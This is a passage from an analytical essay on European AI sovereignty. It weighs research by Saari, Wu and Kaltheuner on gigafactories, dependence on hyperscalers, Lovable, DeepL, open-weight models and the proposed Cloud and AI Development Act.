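The connection between the public money and the site is much weaker. The European Investment Fund (EIF) was already assessing the PIMCO fund 14 months before the announcement, according to its *Environmental and Social Data Sheet* (2024), so the two-day gap means little. The PIMCO fund had also already invested in Milan by the time of the announcement, according to the EIF's *EIF and CDP Equity jointly invest € 200 million* (2025). The public €200 million is about a ninth of the €1.8 billion the fund eventually raised. It is not a grant, since the public investors expect a return, and an EU guarantee covers €86 million of their stake. If a hyperscaler used the Lacchiarella site, public money would have made its building slightly easier to finance.

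The site may not be mainly for AI. Zavodov says that conventional cloud data centres need to be near cities, whereas AI sites can go wherever energy is cheap, and that conventional cloud makes up three-quarters of European demand. If Lacchiarella is a conventional site, it still illustrates Europe's dependence on hyperscalers but has little to do with handover blindness.

After finishing the study, Saari and Wu received what they call "limited information" from the European Investment Fund. A footnote directs readers to issue 16 of *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*, where Saari and Kaltheuner discussed the case under the title "Industrial Policy for the Hyperscalers?" By late June, they no longer posed this as a question. In their article, Kaltheuner and Saari cite Apto as an example of European projects that "end up partnering with large AI companies as anchor clients". They do not name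 the client or explain how they know there is one, and the study supports only the claim that there is "probably" one.

### Who will fill the gigafactories?

The EU's gigafactory rules support Saari and Wu's argument better than Apto does. At a roundtable in Amsterdam in March 2026, Saari and three other researchers agreed that European industry had shown little demand for gigafactories, according to Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Gigafactory* (2026). The July call for bids could make up for this weak demand by allowing hyperscalers to be "anchor customers", the large early users that make a site commercially viable, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions.

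Bidders that rely on a few big customers must present a plan, with deadlines, for attracting more customers from Europe. The Commission therefore recognises the risk, but it also accepts that European demand may not be enough at first. The European AI Forum, an industry body that supports the gigafactories, had warned in March that the project would lose credibility if hyperscalers dominated the consortia that build and run them (EAIF, 2026). Hyperscalers are allowed to rent space, but companies were still forming bids in November, so nobody yet knows how much they will rent.

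The public share of funding for the EU's AI gigafactories is smaller than the headlines suggested. The Associated Press put the offer at €10 billion in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), but the EU itself has committed only €1 billion so far. Participating states must at least match that amount, and another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will still be American.

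The tender also weakens one of Saari and Wu's objections. They had warned that taxpayers would bear the risk of chips going out of date. The proposed sites would open in 2027 or 2028 with chips that one asset manager expects companies to phase out by 2028. Under the July rules, private consortia buy the chips, and public authorities commit to buying computing time once a site is running. The EU's commitment cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Taxpayers could still pay for time on old machines, but investors now bear most of the risk.

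### Are models really levelling off?

Saari and Wu also argue that training will matter less as "model capabilities saturate", and that public investment in training sites may prove partly misallocated. Saari makes the same assumption in the bubble essay, where he writes that capabilities are beginning to plateau and that the leading developers' benchmark scores are converging. Convergence is weak evidence for a plateau, since scores can converge while every developer improves.

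The premise was wrong, because capabilities rose quickly throughout 2026. By the autumn, AI systems were finishing software projects that take skilled people days and proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. In the same month that the study came out, *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a brief from the US law and economics think tank ICLE, described the gap between the best systems and the next best as widening. ICLE draws the opposite policy lesson, that Europe should not cut itself off from the best computing and models.

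If AI progress does not plateau, Saari and Wu can no longer argue that training sites are a poor investment because training is becoming less important. The handover problem remains, because better models attract more users and every use needs inference. Landlords' discounts, neoclouds' debts and Nvidia's position do not depend on a plateau either. Progress may even strengthen the hyperscalers. Kaltheuner and Saari point out that the most capable models are proprietary and distributed largely through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so European cloud companies cannot offer them.

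### What Saari and Wu propose

Saari and Wu make four main proposals, which the Vienna slides modestly label "not solutions, but..".

They would prioritize energy and grids over chips, because a power line stays useful even if demand for AI falls. That is sensible, but it does not determine who gets the electricity. In their worst-case scenario, easier permits and energy policies meant to make Europe independent end up helping foreign companies. Energy investment would need rules on who may connect to the grid, and they do not propose any.

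Saari and Wu also want public buyers to put up the buildings first and buy chips later, once prices have fallen. They say this could cut costs tenfold but show no calculation. Older chips make sense for much inference and for modest models, but they are a handicap for training the most advanced ones. That handicap is more serious than Saari and Wu assumed because capabilities have not levelled off.

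Buying from several chip suppliers would give governments more bargaining power with Nvidia. But the study's examples, Groq and Cerebras, are both American, and elsewhere the study describes Nvidia's December 2025 deal with Groq as effectively buying a competitor.

Saari and Wu's most useful proposal is to pool demand and supply on a common platform. A hospital or a small software company alone cannot guarantee years of constant use, but thousands of customers together might, and a neocloud could then borrow without relying on Microsoft. Saari and Wu do not estimate how much demand Europe could pool. At the Amsterdam roundtable, Saari described a "federated, modular, and open-source" version in which gigafactories and private providers share their capacity. He also warned that engineers at European start-ups tend to care more about efficiency and ease of use than about sovereignty, so they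 would have little reason to switch to a platform that was harder to use than Amazon's.

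## Can European AI companies make Europe less dependent?

Saari's latest work with Kaltheuner, who now advises the AI Now Institute, is about European start-ups that build on US technology. *Series: What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) ran on the website Tech Policy Press between June and September 2026. It challenges an assumption they find behind most EU policy on AI, that "the more European AI companies there are, the better for Europe".

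They accept that European AI companies can succeed, but they doubt that Europe keeps most of the money these companies make. A European Commission report counts more than 4,100 AI start-ups in the EU, worth a combined €161 billion. The count is based on where companies have their headquarters, so it doesn't show how much of their revenue goes to US suppliers.

### Lovable and its suppliers

Lovable, a Stockholm company founded in 2023, lets people build a website or an app by describing it to a chatbot. Investors value it at $6.6 billion. It has no model of its own and passes its customers' requests to models from Anthropic and Google. In *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) use Lovable to make three arguments against relying on the application layer.

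One risk is that suppliers become competitors. In April 2026, images on X appeared to show an app builder inside Anthropic's own chatbot, which would compete with Lovable's entire product. Weeks later, Anthropic launched a legal service aimed at the customers of Harvey and Legora, two start-ups that run on its models. Kaltheuner and Saari fear that European companies will become an "outsourced R&D department", paying to find out what customers want before a US supplier copies the product or buys the company. Many of these companies' investors would welcome a sale. Lovable has 54 investors, mostly venture funds, and Google's growth fund CapitalG led its latest funding round.

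The images show a rival product, but not whether Lovable lost customers to it. A company can also succeed while relying on a supplier that competes with it. Kaltheuner and Saari list Netflix among the winners of the internet era, and it has long rented computing from Amazon, which owns Prime Video. They argue that AI applications are different because they rent "their defining capability" from suppliers. That difference is real, since Netflix could stream the same film from another cloud, whereas a weaker model would make Lovable's product worse.

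Suppliers also control prices and access. Anthropic recently replaced a flat rate with charges based on use, which disrupted the budgets of companies building on its models. Many start-ups protect themselves by switching between models, but then they cannot tune their product closely to any one of them. Switching also doesn't help if every supplier raises its prices, which Kaltheuner and Saari expect because they think suppliers are keeping prices artificially low to win customers.

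That expectation looks doubtful. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) cites an estimate by analysts at SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from below 40% at the end of 2025 to more than 70% by spring 2026. At 70%, customers pay over three times what it costs to run the model. Anthropic also has to recover the cost of developing its models, but it is not selling inference at a loss.

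The same estimate strengthens their remaining argument, that revenue flows to the suppliers. Lovable has to pay a model developer or a cloud company for every request, and at the estimated margins much of that payment is profit. Google can earn from Lovable through cloud fees, its Gemini models, its stake in Anthropic and CapitalG's shares in Lovable. In June, Lovable announced a deal that should increase its use of Google's cloud fivefold. Kaltheuner and Saari write that model and cloud costs take "a substantial share of revenue" at application companies, but they give no figure for Lovable or any other company.

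Antonio Calcara, a researcher on technology and geopolitics, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that Europe should secure access to the best models and compete in applications. In *The smart second mover*, Saa-Requejo and a co-author make the related argument that a European race to build frontier models, the most capable ones at any moment, would be a costly mistake. They argue that nobody knows which part of the industry will earn the profits, and that it may be the companies that put AI to use.

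Kaltheuner and Saari agree that applications can be good business, but rightly deny that this amounts to independence. However, they never compare Lovable with a realistic alternative. If Lovable did not exist, its customers would probably use a US app built on the same US models, and Europe would earn even less.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Calcara's strategy depends on Europe having reliable access. In early June 2026, Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within days, the US government imposed export controls on them, citing national security (Ballesteros and Lundblad, *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, 2026). Kaltheuner and Saari observed that almost everyone in Europe took this as a warning that access could end overnight.

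The immediate damage in Europe was probably small, because few products could have depended on models that were only days old. The political effect was much larger. In *Data dive*, Adshead (2026) describes a wave of EU and British measures to develop their own technology, although the Commission had presented its main package on 3 June, before the order. In the meetings Kaltheuner attended, the aim shifted within weeks from sovereignty to getting access to the best US models, whatever that required.

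The episode counts against Calcara's position, though less than the alarm over it suggested. A contract with Anthropic would not have protected a European customer, because Washington made the decision. But a restriction on two new models is a weak reason to give up the best US models altogether. In the first part of their series, published that same week, Kaltheuner and Saari argued that Europe was worrying about the wrong thing, because the money would go to US companies even if access were fully secure.

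### Why DeepL went to Amazon

In April 2026 DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, told paying customers that it would no longer use only its own servers, because it was entering a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. DeepL had seemed to avoid Lovable's problems. It trains its own models in a Swedish data centre, and it built its reputation partly on processing customers' text on its own servers in Germany and Iceland. Many people saw the change as a betrayal of Europe.

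Kaltheuner and Saari think DeepL had little choice but to use AWS. Its big customers are multinationals that want the same service everywhere. It is moving into live voice translation, where even a short delay spoils the conversation, so it needs servers near users on every continent. Building them itself would have required heavy borrowing in the year it planned to go public. AWS also runs an online marketplace where large companies buy software through accounts they already have, which helps DeepL reach customers who might otherwise use Google Translate.

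This is an example of handover blindness in a private company, which can pay to train its own models and still need a hyperscaler afterwards. Kaltheuner and Saari infer DeepL's motives from its situation, not from the company's statements. They also write that no European provider could have offered what DeepL needed. That is plausible for live voice translation worldwide, but much less obvious for translating a German company's contracts.

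They also do not mention that DeepL is in a much better position than Lovable. DeepL owns its models, so it can move them to another cloud if Amazon raises its prices. Lovable relies on Anthropic's models, which it cannot move. Training a model in Europe therefore provides some independence, even when the model runs on a US cloud.

Many AI start-ups are in DeepL's position. SOMO found in 2025 that 10 of 12 leading ones relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The sample is small, and the count does not measure how hard it would be for any of them to leave. But the finding makes it difficult to explain DeepL's decision by a lack of loyalty to Europe among its managers.

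### Could open-weight models break the dependence?

Kaltheuner and Saari call open-weight models, which anyone can download, the most serious counterargument. If these models were as good as the proprietary ones, Lovable could stop paying Anthropic and run an open-weight model on rented machines in Europe.

Kaltheuner and Saari say that open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had caught up with the leading group by mid-2026. Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the most advanced models led those behind them by three to four months on average, down from as much as one to two years in 2023–24. She adds that the gap is wide for some tasks and negligible for many others. It may hardly matter for a tool that builds simple websites.

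European clouds were much further behind when Kaltheuner and Saari checked them in June 2026. The largest model offered by Germany's IONOS was Llama 3.1 405B, which had last led the field in mid-2024. France's Scaleway did best, with a model that had been near the frontier in late 2025. The clouds lacked most of the leading open-weight models of 2026.

The reason is the cost of idle chips. A large model needs chips reserved for it alone, and a European provider, unlike Amazon or Google, has few products of its own to run on them while it waits for customers. A start-up with good engineers can instead rent bare servers, for instance from Hetzner, and install the newest model itself, but then it pays for the idle hours. So in mid-2026 the cost of keeping open-weight models running was a bigger obstacle than their quality, as Saari and Wu's work on inference would lead one to expect.

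Open-weight models also create dependence, because few companies can afford to develop the largest ones. Kaltheuner and Saari point out that users need those companies to keep releasing new models under open licences. In July 2026 Maximilian Negele, an AI governance researcher affiliated with Oxford, said that China was already restricting access to some of its open models. This risk is milder than that of being cut off from a proprietary model, because downloaded copies keep working and users lose only future versions.

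A short technical lag does not make models interchangeable, either. The International Center for Law & Economics reports that over the past year, output from the best models became much more valuable than output that was merely good. It cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $44 billion in a few months. Open-weight models give European companies an alternative if a supplier mistreats them, but many customers evidently still find the best model worth its price.

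### What would the Cloud and AI Development Act change?

The Commission proposed CADA in response to a shortage of computing capacity and European providers' shrunken share of the cloud market. It aims to triple Europe's capacity and direct a small part of public-sector demand to European providers. The Commission reasons that more data centres would ease the shortage and that public customers would give European companies a base to grow from.

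Kaltheuner and Saari see a "gaping hole" in the plan because it treats cloud computing as one product. Hetzner rents out servers cheaply but offers no ready-made access to AI models. Scaleway offers that access but lacks Amazon's worldwide reach. A company that wants Anthropic's models gets them mainly through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so another Hetzner data centre would not meet that demand.

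A capacity target also doesn't specify who builds the data centres. If US hyperscalers took the same share of the new data centres as they have of today's market, Europe would triple its capacity but remain just as dependent on them. The procurement rules could correct this, but they cover only a small part of demand. Cheaper land and quicker permits would help European builders too, so the bill wouldn't necessarily make Europe more dependent, but it doesn't direct these benefits to European builders in particular.

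Others who want Europe to depend less on the US have come to similar views. In *Exit Strategy*, Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka find many promising elements in the wider package but want stricter safeguards to keep it from benefiting dominant foreign companies. The Irish Times says in *Is the European Union getting real about ending tech dependence?* (2026) that Brussels is moving in the right direction but could push national governments harder.

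CADA is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it. In early November 2026, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* ("The EU is looking for digital sovereignty"), still described CADA's cloud provisions as plans and found that they left room for US companies. She also noted that the Commission was now focusing on industrial uses of AI rather than building highly capable models. This moves the Commission closer to the application strategy that Kaltheuner and Saari criticise.

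### Are data centres a bargaining chip?

Negele thinks US companies building in Europe could be an advantage. He and seven others wrote *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe falls so far behind in AI that it loses its economic and political weight. Caudron writes in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that the scenario came out on 11 June 2026, one day before the US order, and that this coincidence helped make it famous.

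In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a debate with Kaltheuner moderated by Jahangir (2026), Negele distinguishes competitiveness, the value a country creates on its soil, from sovereignty, which is whether somebody else can take that value away. He also wants European companies to build more computing capacity, but thinks too few are doing so. If they won't, he would let US companies build it in Europe. If Washington then restricted access to US models, he argues, European governments could threaten to shut down those data centres.

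Kaltheuner wrote the reply without Saari. Her essay begins with the size of the scenario's proposal, which is to have 15% of the world's AI computing in Europe by 2031. Under the scenario's own demand forecast, that would require 55 gigawatts, up from about 2 today. Running continuously, the sites would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Germany used in 2024. The forecast assumes that demand grows tenfold, so slower growth would reduce both the cost and the need.

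She then asks what Europe would get for it. Chips are scarce, and US states already compete for data centres with tax breaks and looser environmental rules, so Europe would have to offer at least as much. Most of the new capacity would run US models on machines that US companies own. The scenario relies on security guarantees from Washington to keep Europe's access open, yet it also has the US government rationing computing in 2029 and halving Europe's allocation. In the debate she compared this reliance to the belief that trade in energy would keep Russia from going to war.

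Her objection to the guarantees is convincing. Negele's threat is further weakened because data centres in Europe would mostly serve European users, so a government that switched them off would hurt its own hospitals and companies first. The threat would be stronger if US companies also used the sites to serve US customers, or if Europe could keep the machines running with open-weight models.

Kaltheuner is less convincing when she questions whether the largest models will keep improving, since they improved quickly through the rest of 2026. She also suggests that models may become interchangeable, but Negele has a good answer, which is that computing power would keep its value because somebody would still have to run them. Kaltheuner agrees, and adds that most of the profit would then go to whoever owns the machines. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about whether US ownership is acceptable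 if the alternative is not having the capacity.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who helped launch the EuroStack campaign for European technology, agrees with Kaltheuner on this. In *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe* (2026), she calls deals with hyperscalers "horrifying and unnecessary". She writes that European companies know how to build data centres and that there is plenty of money to build them if customers appear. In November she again criticised energy and permitting incentives for hyperscalers (*‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, 2026).

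### What Kaltheuner and Saari recommend

The third part of the series, *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026), appeared on 14 September. Kaltheuner and Saari admit they have no "silver bullet". They want governments to stop planning for a single future and to follow closely where the market is going.

Kaltheuner and Saari would start with a future in which several models are good enough for most purposes and customers can switch cheaply, because they see buyers already moving to open-weight models. This could turn out badly for Europe in two ways. If models become cheap and interchangeable, the profit may go to chip makers and to whoever runs the models at the lowest cost, which today means the hyperscalers. Or model developers may move into business software and automated assistants that customers find too expensive to remove. Kaltheuner and Saari credit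 this second possibility to researchers Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur.

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) distinguishes possible AI markets by whether models become interchangeable and how much capital a company needs to compete. If interchangeable models become cheap to train and run, he compares the market to generic medicine, which has many suppliers. If they remain expensive to produce, he compares it to crude oil, where only giants can afford to drill. Europe could not tell from better open-weight models alone which of these markets it is heading for.

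Kaltheuner and Saari therefore want policy to make the market more open, competitive and interoperable, meaning that customers can combine and replace services from different companies. Public buyers could insist on the right to switch providers and could create demand for open-weight models. Interoperability rules would have to be in place before companies and public bodies are locked in. They reject the objection that governments should not shape markets, arguing that a few US companies already do so through discounted computing, financial guarantees and acquisitions such as Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

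Caffarra accepts their argument about the cloud but has little faith in this remedy. She writes that years of cases against Google, Apple and Amazon did not give Europe a cloud industry, and that the right to switch is of little use without an alternative. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic are nevertheless investigating the risk of monopolies in AI. But investigations take years, and Kaltheuner and Saari's own account of models missing from European clouds supports Caffarra's point about the lack of alternatives.

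Caffarra's examples also show that customers have more choice than the series suggests. Kaltheuner and Saari write that neither businesses nor the public sector can make meaningful choices anywhere in the AI supply chain, but Airbus has chosen Scaleway, and the Dutch central bank has chosen StackIt, the Schwarz retail group's cloud service. Such contracts may have little to do with AI at first, but they give European providers the steady income they need before they can risk buying chips for the newest models.
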